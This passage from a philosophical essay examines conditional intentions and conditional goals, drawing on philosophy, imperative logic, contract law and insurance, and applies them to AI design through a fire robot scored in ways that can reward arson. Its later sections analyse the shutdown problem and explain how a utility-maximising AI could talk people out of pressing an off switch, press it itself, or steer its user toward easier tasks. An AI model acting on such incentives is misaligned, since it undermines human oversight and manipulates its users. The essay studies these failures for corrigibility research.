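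The disagreement matters less to the means-end argument than it might seem, because Davidson and Ferrero both regard Elvira as intending to kill Don Giovanni. Neither thinks that finding him restricts her intention in the way his failure to return does. So on either view she has to take account of what the killing requires.

### Ludwig and the crush at the party

Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, defines a conditional intention as a commitment to a contingency plan. The agent has decided what to do if she learns that something relevant to her interests has happened. She does not yet know whether it has happened or will happen, but she can find out without undue burden. Ludwig calls such a condition open and adds a requirement that bears directly on the means-end argument: if the agent can control the condition, it is open only if she has sufficient reason not to exercise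 that control.

This requirement blocks the argument. If an agent can settle whether P holds, and has no good reason to leave it alone, she needs to decide whether to bring P about rather than plan for what to do if P. For example, a host who is free to invite guests or not chooses between an evening with guests and tea and an evening without guests, rather than waiting to see whether any turn up. An agent who does have a conditional intention whose condition she controls must therefore already have a sufficient reason neither to bring that condition about nor to prevent it.

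In *Reply to Ferrero*, Ludwig describes a man who intends to go to a party if his crush will be there. He could make sure that she goes but decides not to, and he is then not committed to doing anything to get her there. Ludwig thinks Ferrero's account has trouble with this case. If the condition is part of the content of the intention, the man intends to go to the party in the condition that his crush is there. Ludwig compares this to intending to have apple pie à la mode, meaning with ice cream and not otherwise. Someone who intends that is committed to getting the ice cream as well as the pie, so the partygoer would be committed to getting his crush to the party.

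Here the means-end argument is an objection to a theory of what conditional intentions contain. It is a good objection to any theory that treats the condition as part of a description of the act, because nothing would then distinguish the conditional intention from a conjunctive one. It is weaker against Ferrero's 2009 account, in which the condition sets the stage for the act. Ferrero says explicitly that coherence requires an agent to take means only to doing Q if P holds. But this reply depends on a rule about which means an agent must take, and calling the condition "inside the content" doesn't explain that rule. Ferrero's *Ludwig on Conditional Actions* also describes the commitment as one "to A-in-condition-C", which makes Ludwig's reading of him natural.

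Ludwig prefers to leave the condition out of the intention's content. He describes a politician who intends to run for office if the incumbent does not. Before learning what the incumbent will do, the politician doesn't register, raise money or campaign, but does try to find out. On learning that the incumbent is standing down, the politician forms a new, unconditional intention to run, and then has to take the means to running. The incumbent's absence is part of the politician's reason to run, but it does not give the politician a reason to keep the incumbent out of the race.

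In another of Ludwig's examples, he intends to retire next year because he expects to have enough money. He retires on the first of January, unaware that his bank has just lost his savings. He based his decision on bad information, but he has still retired intentionally. If "with enough money" were part of what he intended, he would not have carried out his intention.

### Where the two accounts still differ

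Ferrero and Ludwig agree that making the material conditional true doesn't count as success for a conditional intention, and that the intention becomes moot when its condition can no longer hold. Ludwig is willing to call a moot intention "satisfied", but only as a limiting case, and like Ferrero he gives priority to carrying the intention out.

Ferrero and Ludwig disagree about what happens when the agent learns that the condition holds. Ferrero thinks the original intention continues, with its condition moved into the background. Suppose Masetto hears that Don Giovanni has made his attempt, sets off to beat him, and discovers on the way that the story was false. He should go back to his original conditional plan, which is easy to explain if he never lost it. Ludwig replies that it is Masetto's preferences about what to do in each possible situation that stay the same, and that he forms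 conditional or unconditional intentions to suit them as his beliefs change. Masetto should do the same thing on both accounts, and Ferrero expects that the two could mostly be translated into each other.

Ferrero conceded more about how many conditions an intention contains. In 2009 he had argued that almost every ordinary intention is really conditional, since people don't intend to carry out their plans if there is an earthquake or a medical emergency. By 2015 he was uneasy about this and accepted that he needed to separate real restrictions from background assumptions. He still rejected Ludwig's proposal that only open conditions count.

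Gillessen argues that the unspoken clauses are unnecessary. A man who intends to go to the theatre at seven doesn't intend to go if an earthquake has devastated the city by then. His intention needs no clause about earthquakes to exclude that case, because a plain intention to do something isn't an intention to do it no matter what. This matters for the means-end argument because, if the clauses are there and Ludwig's objection to conditions in the content is right, the theatregoer is committed to doing what he can to make every one of their conditions true.

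Ferrero also gave a reason not to define conditional intentions in terms of reasons for action. In his example, someone in Chicago intends to leave a party fifteen minutes after arriving if the temperature in Jakarta is 76.5°F by then. The temperature is no reason to leave, but anyone can understand the intention and tell whether the guest has acted on it. Ludwig accepts that a person could have such an intention, but he thinks it would be irrational, like an intention to drink a can of paint after a blow to the head, unless it served a larger plan such as making a point.

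Machines can easily have conditions as arbitrary as this one, so the difference between the two accounts matters for the fire robot. Suppose that the manager's instruction is the robot's only goal and that the robot can start or prevent fires at will. On Ferrero's account, it can intend to put out a fire if there is one, and it can start one or not without being incoherent. On Ludwig's account, it has no sufficient reason to refrain from starting or preventing fires, so "if there is a fire" is not yet an open condition for it. It first has to decide whether there will be a fire, and the instruction doesn't help it decide. Neither account requires the robot to start a fire as a means of carrying out the instruction.

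### Influence without control

Ludwig's requirement about control does not exclude Masetto, who has every reason to prevent the seduction if he can, but can only make it less likely. Ferrero praises Ludwig's discussion of how an agent should handle a power to control or influence a condition, and the difference between control and influence matters here. An agent with control can settle whether the condition holds, whereas an agent who has used her influence may still not know whether it will hold, and so still needs a plan.

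A spy who intends to swallow a cyanide pill if she is captured will do everything she can to avoid capture. Someone who intends to retire early if her savings are large enough may well save harder. Both have real conditional intentions, but they try to prevent or bring about the conditions for other reasons. The spy wants to live and the saver wants to stop working, and they would have had those reasons even if they had never made the plans.

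An agent can also interfere with what she learns about the condition without affecting the condition itself. Ferrero reports a case from the philosopher Alec Walen in which a man has promised a friend $5,000 if the friend's business fails. They have since fallen out. The man won't break his promise, but he changes his email address without telling the friend. If the friend finds him and tells him that the business has failed, he will pay. Ferrero suggests tentatively that someone with a conditional intention may not deliberately shield herself from easily obtained evidence about its condition, though Walen's case makes him suspect that any such rule is rather weak. Ludwig is stricter. He holds that a conditional intention includes a commitment to investigate the condition or at least stay alert to it. By his standard, a robot that intended to put out any fire and then unplugged its smoke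 detectors would violate this commitment, even though it had not changed the likelihood of a fire.

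## Conditions in commands, bets, contracts and insurance

The man who promised his friend $5,000 if the business failed has a motive to avoid learning that it did, because the failure would cost him money. Such motives are common when a conditional binds two people. A child told to wear a coat if she goes outside can avoid wearing it by staying indoors. A house buyer can get out of a sale that depends on a mortgage by deliberately failing to get one, and a homeowner with a generous fire policy may have a motive to burn the house down.

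### Staying in to avoid the coat

In his paper "Truth" (1959), the philosopher Michael Dummett discussed the command "If you go out, wear your coat." Suppose a child can't find his coat and stays in to comply. Dummett thought that the child had obeyed, because the order amounts to "Don't go out without wearing your coat." He therefore denied that, at least when the person commanded can decide whether the condition holds, such a command works like a conditional bet, which is off if its condition fails.

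Vranas (2008) disagrees in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*. He represents a command by two propositions that can't both be true, one stating when the command is satisfied and the other when it is violated. If neither is true, the command is avoided. "If you love me, kiss me" is satisfied by love and a kiss, violated by love without a kiss, and avoided if there is no love, whether or not there is a kiss. On this account, the child who stays in complies only in the sense that he doesn't violate the order. Vranas also considers someone who stays in but wears the coat. That person satisfies "Don't go out without wearing your coat", but he doesn't seem to satisfy "If you go out, wear your coat."

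Dummett had another argument, which covers conditions outside the recipient's control. Satisfying a command and avoiding it have the same consequences, he said, since neither exposes anyone to punishment and neither earns a reward. So the distinction has no significance. Vranas replies with two commands:

- If it rains at noon, close the window at noon.
- If you don't close the window at noon, let it not rain at noon.

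"If it rains, close the window" and "If the window is open, keep it from raining" are both violated only when it rains and the window is open. But closing the window when it rains satisfies only the first command, and dry weather with the window open satisfies only the second. A logician who ignored the difference between satisfying a command and avoiding it, which happens when its condition is false, would have to treat the two as one command. *Imperative conditionals* (2015) makes a similar point about "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine!" The speaker wants the attack to conform to the weather, not the weather to the attack.

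Vranas seems right about the logic, but Dummett's remark about punishment and reward matters for incentives. If a mother only punishes disobedience, her son can avoid punishment either by wearing his coat outside or by staying in, so a boy who hates the coat will stay in. If she gives him a biscuit whenever he goes out in his coat, he has a reason to go out. Whether staying in is as good for him as going out in his coat depends on what she punishes and rewards, which can vary while the command stays the same.

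### What "ought" applies to

Moral rules raise a similar problem. John Broome distinguishes two readings of a rule such as "If you keep a dog, you ought to exercise it." On the narrow-scope reading, "ought" applies only to the second half, so if you keep a dog, you have a duty to exercise it. On the wide-scope reading, "ought" applies to the whole conditional, so everyone has a duty to make it true that if they keep a dog, they exercise it.

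Someone can comply with the wide-scope duty by not keeping a dog, but this only prevents the narrow-scope duty from arising. Neither reading gives her a reason to get a dog.

The readings also differ once she has a dog. The narrow reading implies that she ought to exercise it, while the wide reading implies only that she ought to exercise it or stop keeping it. Similarly, a chess player in check must move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker, but isn't required to move the king in particular. Means-end coherence is easiest to understand as a wide-scope requirement. The man who has to leave by half past eight to catch his train can comply by leaving or by giving up the trip.

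An agent can prevent P only before it happens. Suppose a robot has the wide-scope duty to make it true that "if there is a fire today, the routine runs." Once a building is burning, the robot can comply only by running the routine. Before the fire, it could also have complied by preventing it, as the material-conditional goal encouraged it to do.

The choice of verb can make this worse. Anthony Kenny, whom Vranas discusses, considered the order "Make it the case that if he proposes you marry him." If the man never proposes, through no doing of the woman's, the conditional is true but she hasn't made it true. On Kenny's view, she hasn't satisfied the order. To satisfy it without marrying him, she has to prevent the proposal herself.

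### A refund if the bet is off

Bettors have a neat way to deal with a failed condition, which is to return the stake. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets of this kind to explain conditional probability, the probability of Q given P. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if P and Q are both true and nothing if P is true and Q is false, and that the bookmaker refunds its price, x, if P is false. The ticket is fair if its price equals its expected return:

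$$x = 100\,\Pr(P \text{ and } Q) + x\,(1 - \Pr(P))$$

Solving for x gives

$$x = 100 \times \frac{\Pr(P \text{ and } Q)}{\Pr(P)} = 100 \times \Pr(Q \mid P)$$

The fair price of a bet on Q that is called off if P is false depends on how likely Q is given P. It doesn't otherwise depend on how likely P is, so this kind of bet looks like a good model for a conditional goal.

Now let the bettor control P. Anna has entered a marathon but may not run. For $40, she buys a ticket that pays $100 if she runs and finishes in under four hours, with a refund if she doesn't run. Compare it with two other tickets at the same price. One pays $100 if she stays at home or finishes in under four hours, which makes it a bet on a material conditional. The other pays only if she runs and finishes in under four hours, and gives no refund, so it is a bet on a conjunction. Her net gains are:

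| Ticket | Runs, under four hours | Runs, slower | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off bet | +$60 | −$40 | $0 |
| Bet on the material conditional | +$60 | −$40 | +$60 |
| Bet on the conjunction | +$60 | −$40 | −$40 |

If Anna's chance of finishing in time is 0.6, running is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = $20 on average with any of the tickets. She would do better to stay at home if she holds the bet on the material conditional, but to run if she holds the bet on the conjunction. Running is also better with the called-off bet, since $20 is better than a refund. If she was only 25% likely to run before buying the called-off bet, it was worth $5 to her on average, and she can raise that to $20 by making sure she gets to the starting line.

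If her chance of finishing in time is 0.3, running is worth 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −$10, so the bet gives her a reason to oversleep and get the refund. She is indifferent only if her chance is exactly 0.4, which makes $40 the fair price. The refund therefore removes the incentive to bring about or prevent P only when the price matches the bettor's own estimate of the chances, and people usually bet because they think the price is wrong.

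Anna's chances can also depend on how she brings P about. If she normally runs only when she feels well, 0.6 may be her chance on those days. Running with a fever would still make P true, but 0.6 would no longer be a reasonable estimate of her chance.

### Sellers who block payment

Commercial promises often have conditions of this sort, and programmers who wanted software agents to trade had to represent them. Khan and Lespérance (2006), in *On the Semantics of Conditional Commitment*, show how the usual substitutes for conditional commitments fail in an online marketplace. Suppose a seller commits to shipping goods if the buyer pays. If the program represents this as the goal that either the buyer never pays or the seller ships after payment, the seller can achieve it by blocking the buyer's payments. Another seller commits to sending a replacement if the buyer returns a defective item.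 If the program represents this as the goal that a return occurs and a replacement follows, the seller may ship a defective item so that the buyer returns it.

Their repair starts from the either-or goal and adds a constraint on the seller's intentions. The seller may intend that the condition never hold only if it knows the condition can no longer come true. Blocking payments is then inconsistent with the commitment. If the buyer's payment has become impossible for some other reason, the seller is free to accept that it won't happen.

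Khan and Lespérance's general ban on preventing the condition works well for payment but badly for replacements. A good seller intends that no defective item ever be returned, and inspects the goods with that aim. She offers replacements because she doesn't know that a return is impossible. The ban would forbid her to have that intention. The two conditions have the same logical form, so a general ban can't take account of the fact that buyers want to be able to pay but don't want to have anything to return.

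### Mortgages and the prevention doctrine

Contract law has a more selective rule, called the prevention doctrine. It applies when a party's duty depends on a condition and that party's own breach contributes materially to the condition's failure. Under section 245 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a court then excuses the condition, and the party must perform as if the condition had not been there.

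The doctrine applies only to a party who commits a breach, so it doesn't affect a seller who prevents defects. But when a buyer agrees to purchase a house on condition that she gets a mortgage, courts commonly hold that she must make reasonable efforts to get one, even if the contract doesn't mention efforts. If she never applies, she can't use the lack of a mortgage to get out of the contract. If she applies properly and the bank refuses, she can withdraw, and she doesn't have to accept a ruinous interest rate to complete the purchase. The doctrine also doesn't apply if the bank would have refused her whatever she did, since her failure to apply then made no difference.

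Klass has a version of this case. Jones, who owns a coffee shop, contracts to buy the building next door, with a clause that releases her if she can't get a loan. She then learns that a Starbucks is opening across the street, and reasons that her best way out of the contract is to do her best not to get the loan. Klass remarks in a footnote that Jones "is ignorant of the contractual duty of good faith."

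Klass thinks Jones's plan is consistent with her conditional intention. She still intends to buy if and only if she gets the loan, even though she is now trying not to get it. He compares her to a niece who intends to go to Paris if she inherits from her rich uncle, and who means to do everything in her power to keep him alive. People judge Jones and the niece differently, but Klass attributes the difference to their reasons and other plans, not to the conditional. If he is right, the duty of good faith must also come from something other than the conditional.

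### Conditions that the promisor keeps to herself

The prevention doctrine covers conditions that the parties wrote into their agreement or that a court reads into it. Promisors also have private conditions, and Klass asks which of these a promisee needs to know about. He calls a condition *background* if the promisor takes for granted, when making her plans, that it will hold or that it won't, and *foreground* if she treats the matter as open.

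A condition can stay in the background even when the agent is aware of it. Jones might admit that she would abandon the purchase if somebody offered her a million dollars to open her dream skydiving school. As long as she does nothing about that possibility, her plans are the same as if she had never thought of it.

Foreground conditions do change what a promisor does before performance is due. In *Chung v. Kaonohi Center Co.*, a Hawaii case, the developers of a shopping mall signed a ten-year lease with the operators of a food concession in January 1972. The tenants arranged financing, ordered equipment and hired chefs. The developers knew this but kept offering the space to others, and in June 1973 they told the tenants it was no longer available. Klass takes this as strong evidence that the developers had intended to honour the lease only if nobody better came along.

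He points out that such a condition harms the promisee in two ways. Suppose a committed landlord would have a 90% chance of performing, and there is an 80% chance that no better tenant will turn up unsought. The condition first lowers the chance of performance to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. It also lets the landlord treat the question as open, so he can consistently look for a better tenant. If his search cuts the 80% to 50%, the chance of performance falls to 45%. A landlord who took it for granted that there would be no better offer couldn't consistently plan around getting one.

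Even a promisor who wants the condition to hold may prepare less to perform. In *Hillcrest Center, Inc. v. Rone*, the owner of a commercial building told a tenant that she intended to buy the lot next door for parking. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld a finding of fraud on evidence that she had never intended to buy unless she found a tenant for a new building there. Klass observes that she had less reason to raise funds or put down a deposit until she found that tenant, however hard she looked.

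Unlike Jones, the mall developers had no agreed condition to use as a defense. The Hawaii court upheld damages for emotional distress on the theory that the developers had broken the lease wantonly or recklessly. Klass argues that their conduct also looks like promissory fraud, since they let the tenants rely on a commitment the developers didn't have.

### Burning down an over-insured house

In insurance the danger is usually the opposite, because a policy that pays too much lets the insured person gain from the condition. Most property insurance follows the indemnity principle, under which the insurer covers the loss and pays no more. If a fire destroys a house worth $200,000, an owner with full cover receives $200,000 and ends up about where she started. If a careless insurer pays her $260,000, she gains $60,000 from the fire.

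Insurers also exclude losses that the insured person causes deliberately, but this exclusion deters only people who might be caught. Suppose the owner with $260,000 of cover burns down her $200,000 house. She gains $60,000 if nobody finds out, but loses the full $200,000 if the insurer proves arson and refuses to pay. Leaving aside prison and her conscience, arson pays on average if the chance of detection is below 60 ÷ 260, or about 23%. With cover of exactly $200,000, she would gain nothing even if she were certain to escape detection, and with any chance of being caught she would lose on average. The indemnity principle therefore makes the exclusion much easier to enforce.

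Cover is hard to keep equal to value, though, because things lose value and owners know more about them than insurers do. Some car policies, usually for the first two years, pay for a new vehicle after a theft instead of paying the old one's value. The gap between the payout and the car's value is widest just before this protection ends. In a 2002 paper on opportunistic fraud, the economists Georges Dionne and Robert Gagné found that holders of such policies had a higher probability of theft near the end of the protection. This is what we would expect if some owners were arranging their own thefts, though the timing alone doesn't rule out that others just stopped being careful about where they parked.

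A fully indemnified owner loses nothing in a fire, so she has no financial reason to prevent one, and ordinary policies cover fires caused by carelessness. Insurers therefore add a deductible, an amount that the owner bears herself. With a $1,000 deductible, a fire costs her $1,000, so she has a small incentive to keep the condition from being met. Insurers want her to have this incentive because they would rather have fewer fires than an owner who is indifferent to whether one happens.

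The indemnity principle also doesn't work for losses that have no market price. No payment can undo a death, so life insurers agree on a sum in advance, and a beneficiary may value that sum more than the relative's life. In general, the law instead requires a buyer to have some recognised interest in the life insured when taking out the policy, and it bars a beneficiary who murders the insured from collecting. A similar rule would stop Klass's niece from inheriting if she murdered her uncle.

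### Borrowing these rules for the fire robot

The building manager could copy the insurer's exclusion and give the robot no credit for fires that it starts. Somebody would then have to establish who caused each fire, and the robot could still leave the frayed cable alone. Or the manager could copy the indemnity principle and adjust the score so that the robot expects to do equally well with or without a fire. Designers of artificial agents call this compensation. It would remove the robot's reason to leave the cable frayed, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to report the cable.

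If the manager wants fewer fires, he has to add that wish separately, as insurers do with the deductible. People also do this in ordinary instructions, such as "don't smoke; but if you do, at least smoke in moderation." Vranas leaves these out of his logic because they treat some violations as worse than others, which a command with only satisfaction and violation conditions can't do. "Don't let fires start, but if one does, put it out" has the same structure, with the first clause added to the manager's original instruction.

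## Why an expected-utility agent needs a value for the case where the condition fails

A programmer turning the manager's original instruction into a score can copy part of it directly. A day with a fire scores 1 if the extinguishing routine runs and 0 if it doesn't. The instruction doesn't cover days without a fire, which are almost all days, but the program needs a number for them too, called the fallback value, *f*.

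### The formula

Let *p* be the probability of a fire if the robot takes some action, and let *q* be the probability that the routine runs if there is a fire. The robot scores 1 with probability *pq*, 0 with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and *f* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected utility of the action is therefore

$$EU = pq + (1-p)f = f + p(q-f)$$

A fire is worth *q* to the robot on average, and a day without a fire is worth *f*. As long as its actions don't change *q* or *f*, the robot gains by making a fire more likely if *q* is greater than *f*, and less likely if *q* is smaller. It is indifferent only if the two are equal.

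The conjunctive goal is the case where *f* is 0, and the material-conditional goal is the case where *f* is 1. In Anna's called-off bet, the $40 refund on a ticket that pays $100 is a fallback value of 0.4, which is why she was indifferent about running when her chance of finishing in time was 0.4.

The fallback value doesn't affect the robot's choice between two actions under which a fire is equally likely. If testing the pumps raises *q* from 0.9 to 0.95, the robot gains *p* × 0.05, whatever *f* is. So every version of the robot has the same reason to test its pumps, as it did under the original instruction. For the same reason, a manufacturer could learn no more about the fallback value from a simulator where fires start at random than from tests in burning buildings.

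Now let the robot influence *p*. Suppose that the routine works on nine fires out of ten, and that the natural risk of a fire is 0.01 a day. The robot can sit idle, or it can use the solvents to start a fire, which makes *p* equal to 1. It can also bring *p* down to 0 by cutting the power and sending everyone home. The expected utilities are:

| | Remove all fire risk | Sit idle | Start a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
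| *f* = 0, *q* = 0.9 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| *f* = 1, *q* = 0.9 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| *f* = 0.9, *q* = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *f* = 0.9, *q* = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.896 | 0.5 |

With a fallback value of 0, arson scores a hundred times as high as doing nothing. With a fallback value of 1, the best action is to empty the building, which scores only 0.001 more than doing nothing but still wins if the score contains no penalty for closing the office. Real optimisers have behaved in both of these ways.

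A fallback value of 0.9 equals the pumps' current *q*, so the robot has no preference about fires. This seems to be what the manager asked for, but a change in *q* ends the indifference even if nobody changes the robot's goal. If a forklift damages the main pump and *q* falls to 0.5, the robot prefers a day without fires and has a reason to send everyone home. If a technician instead fits a better pump and *q* rises to 0.95, starting a fire scores 0.95 while sitting idle scores 0.9005.

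The robot can also stop being indifferent while the pumps stay the same, because *q* may depend on how the fire starts. 0.9 might be right for electrical fires in the roof, but if the robot lights some paper in a metal bin directly under a sprinkler, its chance of putting the fire out may be 0.99, and arson is again the best action.

### Why zero isn't neutral

A programmer could easily choose a fallback value that rewards arson by accident. If they score the robot by counting the fires it has put out, they have set *f* to 0, because the count is zero on a day without fires. If they instead check each evening that no fire went unanswered, they have set *f* to 1, because a day without fires passes the check. Both are natural ways to test whether the robot did its job, and a programmer can use either without considering whether fires are good or bad.

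Scoring quiet days at 0 doesn't leave them out of the calculation, though it's especially tempting because it seems to. As Pruss (2025) points out, the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. Scores of 1 for a rescue, 0 for a blaze and 0 for a quiet day describe the same robot as scores of 100, 99 and 99, and on both scales the quiet day is exactly as bad as the blaze.

What matters is where the case without P lies relative to the two cases with P. For any three utilities, rescaling so that P with Q scores 1 and P without Q scores 0 gives

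$$f = \frac{U(\text{no } P) - U(P \text{ without } Q)}{U(P \text{ with } Q) - U(P \text{ without } Q)}$$

The utilitarian rule that Chappell considered gives a fulfilled desire +1, a thwarted desire −1 and a cancelled desire 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cancelled desire is worth 0.5. So under this rule, the woman with the conditional desire for ice cream does better to work up an appetite whenever there is more than an even chance of ice cream in the freezer.

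### A fuller utility function

The manager could avoid the problem by assigning a value to every outcome he cares about. Suppose he assigns a utility of 0 to a day without a fire, −20 to a day when the robot puts out a fire, and −100 to the loss of the building. The −20 accounts for the damage a small fire does even when the pumps work.

This utility function expresses the conditional goal: if there is a fire, the robot will try to put it out, because −20 is better than −100. If *q*, the chance of success, is 0.9, the expected utility of a fire is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−100) = −28, so arson scores −28. Sitting idle scores −0.28, because it leaves a 1% chance of fire, and removing all risk of fire scores 0.

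In the rescaled version, the fallback value is 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25. This is greater than any possible *q*, so the robot will never want a fire, however good its pumps are.

The robot's incentives are also about the right size. If one unit of utility represents $1,000, eliminating the risk of fire is worth up to $280 a day to the robot. If that risk stays at 0.01, pumps that never fail are worth $80 a day. A manager could reasonably agree with both figures and might be glad to have a robot that reports frayed cables.

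So maximising expected utility doesn't require an agent with a conditional goal to bring about the condition, and in this example it gives the agent a strong reason not to. The arsonist robot also maximises expected utility, but it prefers fires because somebody gave days without a fire the same value as losing the building.

### Conditions to prevent, promote or leave alone

The right fallback value depends on how much the designer wants the condition to hold. For fires, it should be above 1. For the host who says "If a guest comes, offer her tea", it may be much lower. Suppose she values an evening with guests and tea at 10, an evening with guests but no tea at 3, and an evening alone at 0. If we rescale these so that guests with tea is 1 and guests without tea is 0, the fallback value is about −0.43. An assistant with her utilities would have an incentive to invite guests even if it could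 not serve them tea.

If running out of tea would embarrass the host, and she values that evening at −5, the fallback value becomes one third. The assistant should then invite guests only if it has a better than one in three chance of being able to serve tea. The host may be happy with this incentive too, since she likes having guests.

Designers sometimes want an agent to leave the condition alone, because somebody else should decide whether it holds. The standard example in AI research is a shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a more general "switch problem", in which pressing a button should change an AI's utility function. The AI should want to keep this mechanism working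 but have no preference about whether anyone presses the button.

The utility function that worked for fires fails for an off switch. In a discussion under the blog post *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the post's author suggested a ranking with the same structure. The best outcome is that nobody presses the off switch, the next best is that somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that somebody presses it and the AI stays on. A commenter objected that an AI with these preferences would have an incentive to manipulate people's decisions about the switch.

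The author had in mind the preferences of the person with the switch, for whom the ranking is sensible. She would rather not need to turn the AI off, but if she does, she wants the switch to work. Her preference for not pressing it does no harm, because she decides whether to press it. An AI with the same ranking, however, gains by talking her out of pressing it. The commenter also observed that the ranking requires only that the press and the shutdown coincide, when the person with the switch presumably wants the press to cause the shutdown.

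For a condition like this, *f* has to equal *q*, and we have seen how easily a new pump can break that equality. The shutdown case is harder because *f* itself changes. Suppose an AI expects its work today to be worth 10, and its designers make shutting down on request worth 10 too. Today it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Tomorrow it may have a job worth 12, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, or a job worth 7, which gives it a reason to press the button itself.

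The incentive can outweigh other losses. Changing the probability of a press by some amount is worth that amount times the difference between *q* and *f*, so the AI will accept any smaller loss of expected utility to make the change. Thornley's three theorems suggest that an agent can meet conditions that look harmless and still, in many cases, interfere with the button to cause or prevent a press, even at a large sacrifice. The blog post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that earlier results about shutdown follow straightforwardly from maximising expected utility and don't rely on any special feature of shutdown.

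### How a presupposition becomes a target

"If there is a fire, put it out" takes the fire for granted and asks for something to happen next. A fully spelled-out argument that a maximiser will turn this presupposition into a target looks like this:

1. The instruction ranks P with Q above P without Q and leaves the cases without P unranked.
2. The agent has complete preferences, so it must place the cases without P somewhere in its ranking.
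3. Its preferences also satisfy the other axioms of expected-utility theory, so numbers can represent them, with 1 for P with Q, 0 for P without Q and *f* for the cases without P.
4. The agent's chance of achieving Q if P holds, *q*, is greater than *f*.
5. The agent can make P more likely, and it knows this.
6. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and nothing else in its utility function outweighs the gain from P.
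7. So the agent makes P more likely.

If *f* is greater than *q*, the same reasoning implies that the agent will prevent P when it can. So maximisers don't always try to bring about the conditions their goals presuppose.

Completeness is one of the four axioms behind a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the requirement that an agent can rank any two probability distributions over outcomes. The agent may be indifferent between two options, but it can't have no view. To satisfy completeness, the fire robot must be able to rank, for example, a quiet day against a fire with a 70% chance of a rescue, a comparison the manager may never have considered.

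The other axioms turn such answers into numbers. Transitivity requires that if the robot prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change. So if a quiet day ranks between a blaze and a rescue, there is some chance of a rescue, *f*, at which a fire is exactly as good as a quiet day. Independence means that if the robot prefers a rescue to a blaze, it also prefers a 1% chance of a rescue to a 1% chance of a blaze when the other 99% is the same. Independence is why the fallback value did not affect the decision about testing the pumps.

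These axioms require the agent to have some fallback value *f*, but they don't determine what it is, since 0, 0.9 and 1.25 all satisfy them. People can disagree about whether a rational agent needs complete preferences, and some researchers propose building agents without them. But a program that gives every outcome a single number and compares the numbers has complete preferences whether or not rationality requires them.

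Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show how this affects an assistant that carries out different instructions. Its designers might give it a reward that depends on the current instruction, hoping that it will care only about the current task. But if it maximises the sum of its rewards over time, it has an incentive to get into situations with higher rewards and stay there. For example, it might persuade its user to give it easier instructions.

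Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for each success and succeeds at 95% of spelling checks but only 60% of mathematical proofs. If its user is equally likely to ask for either, it expects 0.775 points from the next request. If it can persuade her to ask for a spelling check 90% of the time, it expects 0.915, so it has an incentive to persuade her. Each task is the fallback for the other, and the designers compared the two when they made a success at either worth one point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute the incentive to the assistant's preferences still being complete across instructions. They are right that completeness matters, but it only requires the assistant to compare the tasks. The assistant prefers spelling checks because the designers chose to add up the points, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that balancing the utilities carefully might avoid this.

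The premise that the agent can influence P concerns its beliefs as well as its actual powers. The blog post *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an AI that regards the state of its button as an "unalterable constant of nature". This AI won't go out of its way to press or break the button, though it might press it by accident. A robot with a fallback value of 0 is likewise no more dangerous than any other as long as it doesn't know that solvents burn. A later version that knows more chemistry may start fires even though its scoring hasn't changed.

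### Can a careful designer fill in every value?

One could reply that the programmer should have done the job properly and asked the manager, who knew that quiet days were best. This objection is largely right about fires. The manager's numbers don't need to be exact, because any utility function that ranks no fire above a rescue and a rescue above a lost building will make the robot oppose fires.

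The manager needs to consider everything else the robot might do about fires. The function with values of 0, −20 and −100 has no penalty for sending the staff home, so the robot would close the office every day to gain 0.28 in expected utility. If the manager adds a penalty of 5 for each day the office is closed, the robot keeps it open. The function also gives every day without a fire the same value, including days when the routine runs anyway. A robot with this function would soak the carpets every morning if that made a fire even slightly less likely, so false alarms need a penalty as well.

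Adding such penalties is ordinary design work. It is easier when the robot has fewer ways to affect the building, and harder when it can find ways that nobody has thought of. Still, these failures come from missing information about what the manager values, a problem that conditional goals share with other goals.

The objection is weaker for the shutdown button. The designer already wants the AI not to influence whether anyone presses it. He can't express this by choosing a better constant, because both sides of the comparison change with the AI's abilities and its work. He would have to keep adjusting one side to match the other, or find some other way to stop the AI from acting on the difference.

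### Utility over whole histories

A different objection is that the argument can't show anything about expected-utility agents in general, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) made this point well known among AI researchers. It holds because utilities can be assigned to whole histories, including everything the agent does along the way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that whatever we see an agent do, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above every other.

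*Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap it back, and repeats this all evening. He is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

The same method produces a well-behaved fire robot. Its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the robot switches on its routine when there is a fire, and otherwise does nothing that affects whether fires happen. It assigns 0 to every other history. This robot has complete preferences and maximises expected utility, but it neither starts fires nor prevents them. So expected-utility theory by itself does not give every agent with a conditional goal an incentive to bring about or prevent the condition.

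The example works because the utility function scores the robot's own conduct. The robot can always choose to switch on its routine, so it can be sure of scoring 1 whether or not there is a fire. In the formula, *q* and *f* are both 1. If the function instead required foam to come out, a robot with unreliable pumps would expect to score less than 1 on a day with a fire. It would then gain from anything that made fires less likely without breaking its rule against interference, such as somebody else replacing the wiring.

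Designers can do this, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as affecting whether fires happen. Running the kitchen's ventilation probably affects the chance of a fire slightly, and so does reporting a frayed cable. People usually give a machine a utility function so that they can specify the results and let the machine work out how to act. A function that specifies all the conduct loses that advantage.

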